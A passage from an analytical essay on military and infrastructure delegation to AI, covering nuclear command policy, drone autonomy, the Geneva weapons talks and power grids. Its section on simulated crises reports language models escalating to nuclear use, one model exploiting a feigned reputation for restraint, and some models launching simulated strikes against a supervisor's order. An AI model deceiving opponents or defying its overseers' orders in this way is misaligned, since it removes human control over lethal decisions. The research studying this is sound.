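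The UN resolution goes further than the Lima statement. In it, the General Assembly demands that humans keep control and oversight of the whole command, control and communications system, including any AI in it, until states eliminate nuclear weapons. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 (UN General Assembly, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, 2025). According to the United Nations, 118 states voted in favour, 44 abstained and nine voted against: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. Every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained (Mennesson and Harjani, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, 2026).

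Britain, France and the United States voted against a text whose central demand resembled a promise they had made in 2022, most likely because they didn't want other countries to set rules for their nuclear forces. The vote alone doesn't show that any of them plans to give AI control of those forces. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* connects the American vote to a wider hostility to international controls on AI. The vote does show that governments may refuse to let others hold them to a promise they made voluntarily.

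Diplomacy between the United States and China went further in 2026. After Xi visited the White House in September, China stated in its account of the meeting that AI must remain under human control. The United States, in its own account, announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Lonergan points out that these arrangements include no enforcement or verification, and she treats them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control.

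The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement, as he described it, covers much more than nuclear weapons, but its wording is looser. A person can be "involved" in an operation without having enough time or information to stop it, and governments could disagree about which operations are "major".

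Trump and Xi also met Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, in Shenzhen. Their joint declaration, reproduced in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), affirms that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. It does not mention AI. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, note that the declaration set no date for the dialogue and contained no arms-control commitments.

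The older agreements that might have supported a new one have weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow the idea of letting an algorithm launch nuclear weapons, but have not formally committed to renouncing it. It still considers AI in nuclear forces a promising subject for cooperation, because worries about military AI and about AI safety in general have given governments new momentum to work together, though the results so far in reducing nuclear risks are modest. It also argues that armed forces adopt new technology slowly, which gives diplomats more time than the pace of AI research suggests.

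### Reasons to automate

A government might automate part of a launch decision for three reasons. It may fear that a first strike will kill its leaders and cut its communications. It may think that new weapons leave too little time for people to respond. Or it may want to convince an enemy that it will carry out a threat even though doing so would be suicidal.

Small nuclear powers worry most about a first strike. The United States has submarines, bombers, hundreds of missile silos and airborne command posts. Within an hour, a country with a few dozen missiles and one command bunker could lose its ability to retaliate, and an automated system might seem a cheap way to protect against that.

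Singer puts the traditional time for checking a warning and weighing a response at 15 to 30 minutes, and argues that hypersonic glide weapons could cut it to less than ten. These weapons manoeuvre and fly lower than ordinary ballistic missiles, so radars on the ground detect them later. Singer would rather regulate such weapons than make symbolic promises about AI launching missiles. He may overstate the loss of time for countries with good satellites, which can still detect the hot exhaust of the rocket that carries the glider up, though these countries would know less about where it was heading. His warning also gives a reason to doubt his own forecast, because leaders with less time to decide have a stronger reason to prepare an automatic response.

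The third reason is that putting a computer in charge of carrying out a nuclear threat could make the threat more believable. If a Russian president threatened a nuclear strike to stop NATO from defending an ally, NATO's leaders might think he was bluffing, because a nuclear-armed opponent could destroy his country in return. A computer would not take that risk into account unless someone had programmed it to. In the game of chicken, a driver can win in a similar way, by throwing her steering wheel out of the window so that the other driver sees she can no longer swerve.

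### The Estonia experiments

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether people find automated threats more convincing. (Horowitz is the former Pentagon official who objects to the phrase "human in the loop".) They asked British people to imagine that Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In this scenario, Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe as soon as NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops.

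In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, he has announced that an AI system will automatically launch nuclear weapons if Russian sensors detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm in both versions that he has given the order, and in the automated version that the system is on.

The first study, in September 2023, divided 800 members of the British public between the two versions. People who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher, on average, than those who read about Putin's personal threat. They were also more likely to strongly oppose military action by Britain and its allies (20%, compared with 10.9%). Automation also raised the estimated chance of an accidental launch by more than 13 points, which may itself have made people more willing to back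 down.

In February 2024, about 1,060 other members of the public took part in a second study. Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentence stating that a computer would make the final decision, in case its strong wording had produced the first result. People again found the automated threat more credible. They were also more inclined to give way to it, but this difference was not statistically significant.

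The third study, in October 2024, surveyed 117 British members of Parliament. Because the sample was small, each MP read both versions in random order. The MPs were about nine percentage points less likely to support military action when the threat was automated. But they put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39% in both versions, and their estimates of the risk of an accident did not differ significantly.

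| | First public study | Second public study | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated threat seemed more likely to lead to nuclear use | Yes | Yes | No |
| Automated threat reduced support for military action | Yes | Not significantly | Yes |
| Automated threat seemed more likely to cause an accident | Yes | Yes | No |

Schwartz and Horowitz call their evidence "somewhat inconsistent". Their theory says that an automated threat works by making nuclear use seem more likely, but the MPs became less willing to fight without thinking nuclear use more likely. The researchers suggest that MPs may have felt less certain about their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer. MPs may also have thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters if they could blame an unprecedented machine. Neither explanation has been tested separately.

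In the first study, Schwartz and Horowitz also expected the automated threat to make people more afraid of Russia, more supportive of military spending and more opposed to nuclear disarmament. It had no significant effect on any of these, perhaps because an explicit nuclear threat alarms people whether or not it is automated. A state that automates might therefore provoke less of a backlash than they predicted.

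In the scenario, intelligence agencies had told participants that the automated system was active. Faced with an actual threat, NATO might not know whether Putin had switched the system on, or had kept a secret way to switch it off. Outsiders would struggle to check a claim about software, as with promises not to delegate. Many participants were also willing to defy the threat, with between 42% and 47% supporting military action in each version of the first study.

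The experiments therefore show that leaders might gain something from automating a nuclear threat. They measured how the targets of a threat respond, not what the person making it is prepared to risk, so they don't show whether leaders would do it. Schwartz and Horowitz oppose such systems and warn states to prepare for an adversary who sees the advantage.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

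In August 2019, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in the online magazine *War on the Rocks* that the United States needed its own dead hand. They thought hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones could leave a president too little time to detect an attack, decide on a response and give the order. An enemy might then hope to destroy American command and control before anyone could use it. Lowther and McGiffin proposed considering an AI system that would detect an attack, select a response people had decided on in advance, and direct the nuclear forces. They reasoned that an enemy wouldn't attack if it knew retaliation was certain.

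Critics doubted that the United States had the problem this was meant to solve. Its submarines would survive a surprise attack, and retaliating a day later would destroy an enemy as thoroughly as retaliating within ten minutes. An attacker might kill the president and disrupt communications, but the government could prepare for that by protecting its communications, dispersing the president's successors and keeping command aircraft ready. These measures cost money but leave the decision to retaliate with people.

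A dead hand of this kind would also have to run all the time, because a surprise attack could come at any time. Suppose that a false alarm convincing enough to trigger the system occurs once every 20 years on average. The chance of an accidental launch is about 0.2% if leaders switch the system on only for a two-week crisis, but about 63% (1 − *e*^−1) if they leave it on for 20 years. The real rate is unknown, and a crisis would probably produce more confusing signals than an ordinary week would. But the example shows that the Soviet Union had good reason to keep Perimeter dormant in peacetime, and that a permanent system would have to be far more reliable than the warning systems that failed in 1979, 1980 and 1983.

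Hackers might also trigger an automated system, or disable it just before an attack. In September 2019, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said he strongly supported putting AI into the armed forces but would pause at nuclear command and control. Schwartz and Horowitz report that almost all scholars, including those relatively optimistic about automation, see substantial risk in removing humans from decisions about using nuclear weapons.

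The response to the proposal supports the restraint argument. Two experts made a public case for a dead hand, and the American government didn't adopt it. But the United States has submarines, so it could retaliate without a dead hand. Weaker states that fear a first strike would find the idea more tempting, and they might debate it in secret.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In February 2026, Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, published simulations in which AI models led rival nuclear powers. He used three large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games against one another. In 20 of them, at least one side used a nuclear weapon, usually a smaller one intended for the battlefield.

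Each model received a description of the crisis, its country's forces and its aims. In every round, it could tell its opponent one thing and secretly order another. Its options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and accidents sometimes made an action more severe than the model intended. No model chose to surrender. Transcend, a peace-studies network, describes what appears to be the same study and reports that Claude Sonnet 4 won most of its games by building a reputation for restraint and then exploiting it. GPT-5.2 was usually more cautious, but escalated sharply in games with a deadline.

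The 95% figure is not evidence of how likely governments are to hand over control. Payne gave the models control at the start, so no president or general had to decide whether to trust them. The figure also doesn't give the probability that an AI would launch a real weapon. The models were playing a game and may have behaved accordingly, and different options or instructions could have changed the result. The study included only 21 games between three models, so its findings are also a poor guide to other systems.

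Payne's results give governments a reason not to let AI control nuclear weapons. A minister who reads that AI models used nuclear weapons in nearly every game is more likely to keep the models away from real ones, so the study may strengthen restraint, though it doesn't measure it. The models' behaviour would matter more if leaders asked them for advice. Singer considers it very unlikely that a leader would follow an AI's advice against his own judgement, but a frightened leader with six minutes to decide may not have a settled judgement. Al-Sibai's *Experts Concerned AI Is Going to Start a Nuclear War* reports that some deterrence experts fear a "slippery slope", in which leaders could come to rely on AI so heavily that they would launch if it recommended doing so.

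### AI in early warning

A president can keep sole authority to launch and still depend on AI to warn him of incoming missiles. The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so governments remain free to use AI in the satellites, radars and data centres that inform that decision. The 2022 statement by the United States, Britain and France also covers actions "critical to informing" the decision, but it commits them only to keeping human control and involvement. They might meet that commitment by having a warning officer watch an AI's conclusions on a screen.

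There are sensible reasons to use AI for this work. It can search far more satellite data than people can, and might tell a rocket's exhaust from sunlight on a cloud more reliably than Soviet software did in 1983. Schwartz and Horowitz add that a country could use it to look for weaknesses in its own command system before an enemy finds them. Better warning could also give leaders more time, which would reduce the pressure to automate anything else.

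Some types of AI are more predictable than others. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) explains that a system built from explicit rules gives the same answer each time it receives the same data, and engineers can trace how it reached that answer. A neural network learns patterns from examples, and people often can't explain its conclusions. There are no examples of a large nuclear attack to learn from, so engineers would have to train the network on simulations and missile tests. Nobody could be sure how it would respond to something that resembled neither.

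AI could also cause the kind of crisis it is supposed to help people understand. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a warning from American and Chinese experts that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, officials in Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to work out whether the other government had attacked them. A RAND researcher quoted by the World Economic Forum said in 2018 that if new AI capabilities convince leaders they will lose by hesitating, AI will make war more likely "even though the humans are still quote-unquote in control".

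The hardest problem for a warning system is that real attacks are so rare. Suppose that the chance of a real attack on any day is one in a million, and that satellites would detect 99% of real attacks but also raise a convincing false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. When the alarm sounds, the probability of a real attack is only about 1%, because false alarms are a hundred times more common than attacks. Now suppose that separate radars give a false reading one time in a thousand. If they also show missiles, the probability rises to about 91%.

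That second check is valuable only because the radars make different mistakes from the satellites. If one AI system interprets both sets of data, an error in its training could affect both readings. Suppose that when it mistakes a satellite image for an attack, it also misreads the radar data half the time. The probability of a real attack after both alarms would then be about 2%, but an officer who believed the checks were independent would put it at 91%. Petrov could doubt his satellite because his technicians had looked for the missiles in another way and found nothing. If software combined all the data into a single confidence score, an officer in his position might never learn that the sensors disagreed.

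## Drones, missile defences and armies

Governments have given software far more control over conventional weapons than over nuclear weapons. Warships have long carried guns that can fire by themselves, and in Ukraine both armies fly drones whose software can steer them through the last part of an attack. Soldiers had practical reasons to accept this. An incoming missile may leave too little time for a person to respond, an enemy may jam a drone's radio link, and one operator cannot watch hundreds of drones at once.

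### Seconds to react

A missile that skims the waves stays below the horizon until it is close to its target. If a ship's radar first detects it at 20 kilometres and it flies at 700 metres per second, it will hit the ship about 29 seconds later. To destroy it five kilometres away with an interceptor that flies at 900 metres per second, the crew must launch within about 16 seconds, because the missile reaches that point after 21 seconds and the interceptor needs almost six to get there. If the crew spend six seconds confirming that the object is real and hostile, an officer has ten seconds left to decide whether to fire, or two and a half seconds per missile if four come at once.

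Slower missiles can also hit a ship before its crew responds. In May 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocets, which fly at roughly 300 metres per second, at the American frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf. The ship's Phalanx gun was on standby instead of in automatic mode. Nobody fired at the missiles, which killed 37 sailors.

The American policy group ARI lists the US Navy's Aegis and the US Army's Patriot as two more systems that can, under defined conditions, select and attack targets without a person triggering each shot. Missile defence suits automation well because few harmless objects fly very fast towards a warship, nobody is on board a missile, and the crew can switch the system off.

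Even so, automatic defences have killed allied aircrew. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that its software had classified as a missile, killing both crew members. Patriot units then kept their launchers on standby to prevent another mistake. Ten days later, a battery detected what looked like an incoming missile, and an officer told the crew to make the launchers ready. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired as soon as they were ready, without an order to fire, and killed an American pilot.

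The Patriot's software followed explicit rules, so engineers could trace what had gone wrong. ARI points out that software trained on examples may fail without warning in unfamiliar surroundings. A model trained on aerial images of Houston, for instance, would do badly on images of Russia or Germany. Decades of experience with automatic missile defences are therefore a poor guide to how safely a drone can identify tanks near a village.

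ARI wants Congress to guarantee people at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon makes a lethal attack. Commanders could waive this rule, and it would not apply to defences that have to react faster. In five seconds a person can press a button, but can rarely check the picture on a screen against other information. The proposal would stop the fastest machines from leaving people out entirely, but give them little effective control.

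### When the radio link fails

Many of the small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by watching video from the drone's camera. Pilots often lose the signal just before impact, because the enemy jams it or the drone drops behind a hill or a building. In February 2025, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, estimated that 60% to 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets. Jakub Jajcay, a volunteer who served in a Ukrainian drone team, calculated that 43% of its sorties hit the intended target. The figure fell to between 20% and 30% when he included missions the team had to call off.

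Terminal guidance lets a drone finish its attack without the pilot. The pilot finds a vehicle and marks it on the screen. Software on the drone then follows the vehicle from one video frame to the next and steers towards it, usually for the last few hundred metres or the last kilometre or two. The drone can still hit the vehicle if its link to the pilot fails.

Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported in March 2025 that terminal guidance raised drones' hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. A unit would then need one or two drones for each target instead of eight or nine. Her figures are rough estimates, not from a controlled trial, and crews may save their best drones for clear targets in good weather. But even if terminal guidance only doubled the hit rate, an army could destroy the same number of vehicles with half the drones. In the delegation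 game, this would be a large military advantage, *g*, for a small loss of human control.

Few drones had this software at first. By Bondar's count, Ukraine bought nearly two million drones in 2024, and about 10,000 of them, or one in 200, used AI for guidance. The software company Auterion said in July 2025 that it would send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits by the end of that year under a Pentagon contract.

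A person selects the target of a drone with terminal guidance, so it isn't an autonomous weapon. Some weapons may select their own targets. Ukrainian intelligence says Russia's V2U drone can find, select and attack targets without an operator, even where jamming blocks all radio signals, according to Just Security. Russia began using it in February 2025. A 2021 UN report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator, but the manufacturer disputes that they were acting autonomously. These claims are hard to check because investigators who recover a drone's computer can learn what the drone was able to do, but may not learn whether it was in autonomous mode.

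| Weapon | Person's last required decision | What the software does next |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun in automatic mode | Switching to that mode | Detects incoming missiles or aircraft and fires at them |
| FPV drone with terminal guidance | Marking one target on a screen | Follows the target and hits it |
| Ukrainian drones in the June 2025 attack on Russian airfields | Selecting a group of targets | Keeps flying if the signal fails, ranks targets and detonates on impact |
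| Harpy | Launching it towards an area | Finds enemy radars and destroys them |
| V2U, as Ukrainian intelligence describes it | Launching it | Finds, selects and attacks targets |

Jamming doesn't force armies to give up control, however. In 2024, Russian units began using large numbers of drones that unwind a thin fibre-optic cable behind them, and Ukrainian units soon did the same. The cable carries the video and the pilot's commands, so an enemy can't jam them and the pilot can steer until impact. But the cable is heavy, can snag on trees and limits the drone's range, often to between 10 and 20 kilometres. Both armies adopted it because they needed drones that could hit their targets, not because they feared AI.

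### More drones than operators

Suppose 200 drones are searching for vehicles and each finds a possible target every ten minutes. Together they send 20 requests for approval a minute. If an operator needs 20 seconds to examine each request, she can handle three a minute, so the army needs seven operators working without breaks, or 67 for 2,000 drones.

An army that can buy 2,000 drones can probably train 67 people to supervise about 30 each, so large numbers alone don't make human approval impossible. But human approval also requires every drone to have a radio link good enough to send a picture, and operators are expensive and vulnerable. If commanders want one person to run the whole swarm, she has to approve groups of targets or a whole mission and leave the individual attacks to the software.

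The swarms in use have been much smaller. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that a Ukrainian unit had used software from the company Swarmer more than a hundred times, usually to coordinate one scouting drone and two bombers. Soldiers chose the target area and authorised the strike, and the drones planned their own routes and timed their bomb drops. The system needed a crew of three instead of nine, which matters to an army short of soldiers.

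The United States is preparing for much larger numbers of drones. In June 2025, the Pentagon asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in the 2026 fiscal year, the first time these systems had their own section of the budget. It also plans to spend about $1 billion on hundreds of thousands of cheap attack drones by the end of 2027. On 30 September 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the US military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). It would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes together under a four-star officer.

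*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials want the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs approval from Congress, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't act in time. The command's mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more on defending and replacing equipment than the United States spends on attacking it.

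These plans make the shortage of drone operators more pressing. An army with a few thousand drones can give each one a pilot, but an army with several hundred thousand would have to decide whether to train pilots on the same scale or do without them. The plans don't prove that the Pentagon will let software choose targets, because people can fly cheap drones.

### What national rules require

The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, require "appropriate levels of human judgment" but not a human in the loop. American diplomats explained in 2016 that the wording was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the situation. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces can use them. Human-supervised systems that defend a ship or base, such as the Phalanx, are exempt from this review. The deputy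 defence secretary can waive the review for other weapons if there is an urgent military need.

In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the 2023 text within 90 days, but the Pentagon had not released it by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Until it does, the 2023 text is the best public guide to American policy.

China has proposed a ban on some autonomous weapons, but has defined them so narrowly that the ban would have little effect. In a 2022 paper for UN talks in Geneva, it listed five features of an "unacceptable" weapon: it is lethal, operates without any human control throughout its mission, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that go beyond what people expected. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, an army could avoid the ban by adding an off switch.

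Russia has argued in its papers for the same talks that existing law is enough and that each state should decide how people control its weapons. Israel's diplomats have said that people will exercise judgment while they develop, test and approve a weapon and when they decide to use it. Engineers and commanders can do all of this before launch, so Israel's position, like America's, would allow a weapon that then chooses its own targets. All four governments can therefore promise human responsibility without promising that a person will approve each attack.

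### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty they used to ban blinding lasers in 1995. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

In 2023, the parties asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group, circulated a draft and revised it after each round. By September 2025, 42 states were ready to start negotiating a treaty based on that draft. A year later, more than 70 were, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

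The experts finished in September 2026, after American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours on the last day revising the text. IANS, summarising a Washington Post investigation, reports that they removed a requirement for people to review targets identified by AI before an attack. They also removed requirements that autonomous weapons be "predictable" and "reliable", and that people consider ethics when using them. According to Human Rights Watch, the final text also dropped references to traceability and explainability, which would have helped investigators find out why a weapon attacked something. It kept a statement that complying with international law requires human judgement and control.

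Writing for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Tan (2026) pointed out in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* that some of these provisions resembled the Pentagon's own rules. As with the UN resolution on nuclear weapons, the American government seems to have objected more to other countries holding it to a standard than to the standard itself. But it can change its own rules whenever it likes, as the order to update Directive 3000.09 shows.

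All 128 parties accepted the weakened text. Human Rights Watch wanted a stronger one but still thought it gave governments enough to begin negotiating a treaty (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026). Governments met at a review conference in Geneva in November to decide whether to begin those negotiations.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal became weaker. He favours a treaty, and his account relies partly on what delegates told him. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon, the draft used the term "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. That night, supporters of a treaty accepted "an instrument", which might not be binding, instead of a protocol. At about two in the morning, governments were still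 to "negotiate" prohibitions and restrictions under the draft. Russia reportedly objected to all three words. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

The conference therefore gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to write an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be legally binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) names seven states that led the effort for a binding protocol: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them. The United States preferred voluntary standards, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant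 step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

Supporters could still write a treaty elsewhere and adopt it by majority vote, as happened with anti-personnel mines. Such a treaty might make autonomous weapons less respectable and harder to sell. But the United States and Russia would probably stay out, and their choices are among those that most affect other countries' security. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, suggests a more modest agreement that these powers might accept. It would copy the Cold War arrangements for handling naval incidents and give governments a forum for sharing information about how they deploy AI-enabled systems, making an accident less likely to start a war.

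### Narrow tasks and wider ones

Those who think armies are showing restraint can argue that they have delegated tasks that machines plainly do better and kept the harder judgements for people. Most of these machines decide little. The Phalanx shoots at objects approaching its ship. A drone with terminal guidance follows a vehicle that a pilot has chosen. Anduril's Altius could carry out an attack alone, but the company says its operators decide on each target. Just Security knows of no reports that the United States has fielded an offensive weapon that selects its own targets, though the Pentagon hasn't explicitly denied fielding one. Horowitz observes that armed forces are often conservative about new capabilities.

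A critic could argue that these weapons took on riskier tasks through a series of modest extensions, and that nobody had to approve the whole sequence. In 1980, automatic guns fired at missiles. By the early 1990s, the Harpy was hunting radars, and by 2025, Russia was reportedly using a drone that could choose among targets on a battlefield. Software making that choice might mistake a family car for a military vehicle, a risk that didn't arise when the target was a missile heading towards a warship. ARI adds that limits become harder to impose once a weapon is in service.

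The dates don't fit a simple slippery slope, though. Armies had the Harpy for about 30 years without filling their arsenals with drones that hunted tanks by themselves. They may have wanted such drones but been unable to buy them, so the delay isn't necessarily evidence of restraint. For most of that time, no cheap computer could reliably distinguish a tank from a tractor. The Harpy's targets, radars, are much easier to find because they transmit signals.

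Cheap drones can now carry computers that recognise vehicles, so we can better test whether armies require human approval out of caution. If they do, we would expect them to keep requiring it even where the software works well and jamming is heavy. The V2U drone would be evidence against this, if Ukrainian intelligence has described it correctly. Armies have kept pilots in control of fibre-optic drones, which is encouraging, but we don't know what the same armies would do at ranges no cable can reach.

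Armies may also give a machine more tasks at the wrong time. Horowitz describes a life cycle in which people first expect too much of a new technology and stop looking for its errors. Later they may trust it less than it deserves. If he is right, the danger is greatest soon after an impressive success, when commanders want the weapon to do more but know little about how it fails.

The evidence up to 2026 fits the critic's account better than the claim that people will refuse to delegate lethal force. Armies have delegated it when the advantage was large, and the most powerful ones have resisted binding limits. But the believer in restraint is right that the delegated tasks are still small. A Phalanx gun doesn't steer its ship, and a drone that chooses which tank to attack doesn't command other drones. An AI would need to direct many such weapons at once to threaten a whole society with them.

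### Commanding an army

A commander interprets the government's aims, divides forces among them, gives orders to people and machines, and decides when to stop. There is no public evidence that any government has given an AI this authority. A human officer would lead the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, despite its name.

The software that exists today helps commanders. Fujimoto and Benz describe applications that assign tasks to drones automatically and propose how soldiers should attack a target. The Pentagon is also connecting its sensors and forces in a programme that uses AI to organise incoming information and speed up commanders' decisions. In 2025, US government auditors recommended that the Pentagon create a framework for measuring the programme's progress, so the programme may be well short of its goals.

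In September 2025, an American general described an experiment in which planning software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. He added that some of the software's plans would not have worked. Staff would still have to find the bad plans, which may take longer than writing three good ones themselves. Some companies want software to do more than plan. Scale AI uses the term "agentic warfare" for systems that would plan, test and carry out multi-step actions.

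Chinese researchers have gone furthest in giving AI command in simulations. The South China Morning Post reported in June 2024 that a team at a Chinese military college had built an "AI commander" that plays the supreme commander in large computer war games. The researchers confined it to a laboratory because the Communist Party commands China's armed forces. This supports the view that rulers guard their own power, although generals who practise against such a program for years may come to trust its judgement.

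Other simulations give commanders reasons for caution. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2024 study in which Rivera and colleagues had five language models make military and foreign policy decisions for imaginary countries. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, though peaceful actions were more common and nuclear strikes were rare. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, Xu and colleagues found that some launched simulated nuclear strikes even when a supervisor had ordered them not to. These results should worry any government that expects obedience, since an officer who disobeyed such an order would lose her command.

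AI could still come to command large forces without anyone deciding to put it in command. When an officer tells a swarm to clear a valley, the swarm's software decides which drone goes where, in what order they attack, and how many to sacrifice. A lieutenant makes the same kinds of decision for a platoon. If the swarm grows from three drones to three hundred, the officer can give the same order, but the software then makes decisions that a much more senior officer used to make. A rule about when a single weapon may fire would not limit how large a force the software commands.

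For now, drone swarms depend on human crews to charge their batteries, load their warheads and repair damage, so a swarm that turned against its own army would soon run out of power and ammunition. This protection will weaken if armies also automate their depots and supply lines.

The separation between conventional and nuclear forces may also weaken. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the Pentagon's plan for linking its forces includes nuclear command and control, so a president might base a decision about a nuclear launch on information from the same network used to run a conventional war.

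## Power grids, markets and other critical systems

Electricity companies and stock exchanges delegate to machines mostly because machines are cheaper and more convenient than people, or because the work is too fast for anyone to do by hand. Unlike armies, they have no enemy who will destroy them if they react too slowly. Grids, markets and other critical infrastructure (systems whose failure would endanger many people) therefore show how people behave when they aren't driven by fear of a military rival.

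### How operators run a power grid

A grid stores little electricity, so power stations must produce almost exactly what customers use at every moment. If they produce too little, their generators slow down and the frequency of the current falls below its target, which is 60 cycles per second in North America and 50 in Europe. If the frequency falls far enough, generators disconnect to prevent damage. That worsens the shortage and can black out a whole region.

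Machines do the fastest work on a power grid. When a tree touches a power line, a device called a protective relay senses the fault and signals a circuit breaker to open, often within a tenth of a second. A person would need longer than that to notice a warning light. Engineers choose the relay's settings in advance, and operators can only reconnect the line afterwards.

To balance electricity supply and demand, a central computer sends power stations new output targets every few seconds, and in much of the United States another program works out the cheapest safe mix of power stations every five minutes. Operators can override both.

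People plan the system and take over in emergencies. In February 2021, a winter storm shut down so many power stations in Texas that operators had to order utilities to cut power to millions of customers. ERCOT, the company that runs most of the state's grid, said later that the grid had been four minutes and 37 seconds from a total collapse.

People long ago handed the grid's fastest decisions to simple devices, such as relays, that each do one task. A relay that trips by mistake usually disconnects one line, and an engineer can find out why it tripped.

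### Where AI has entered the grid

| Layer | Time available | Main uses of AI by 2026 | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Fractions of a second | Early work on detecting faults that ordinary relays miss | Nobody in time, though engineers set limits beforehand |
| Balancing | Seconds to minutes | Forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine | Operators, who can give orders themselves |
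| Control room | Minutes to hours | Recommendations and help with alarms | Operators |
| Planning | Days to years | Demand forecasts, maintenance priorities, checks on applications | Engineers and managers |

AI has made the least progress in protection, the fastest layer of grid control. *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, by the PES PSRC committee of protection engineers, lists neural networks that detect "high-impedance" faults as an emerging application. In such a fault, a fallen line on dry ground may draw too little current for an ordinary relay to detect, but still start a fire.

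In grid control rooms, AI mostly advises operators. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes software that gives them real-time recommendations so they can decide faster at critical moments. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* (2026) calls the operator the "brain of the grid" and presents a tool that runs an AI model on local computers to help with alarms.

An alarm tool doesn't control any switches, but operators act on what it shows them. In August 2003, the alarm software in an Ohio control room failed without anyone noticing. The operators still had all their formal control, but for more than an hour they didn't realise that their lines were failing one after another, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. An AI that hid an important alarm could leave operators similarly unaware of a failure.

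Planners have the most time to check AI's output, and they use AI more freely. PJM, which runs the grid for all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., has a Google tool that reviews applications to connect new power stations, for example by checking whether a developer has the right to use the land. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, PJM's chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), wrote that PJM was not talking about "autonomous operation of the grid" and that operators' discretion was "more important than ever". *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that ERCOT is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for the same kind of connection planning.

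The American government wants to go further, and its Genesis Mission funds AI tools for managing grid operations and supporting operators as they work, according to Larson (2026) in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*. The data centres that run AI have also raised demand for electricity, so operators have more to manage and a stronger reason to accept help.

### Reasons for slow adoption

Utilities have been cautious about AI, partly because they can't always explain what it does. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) thought that few utilities would be able to trace what information an AI system had used, what it had done and why. Wilden reports that this problem and uneven results limit wider use. This is a good reason for caution, but it also means that many utilities would struggle to investigate a mistake by the AI they already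 have.

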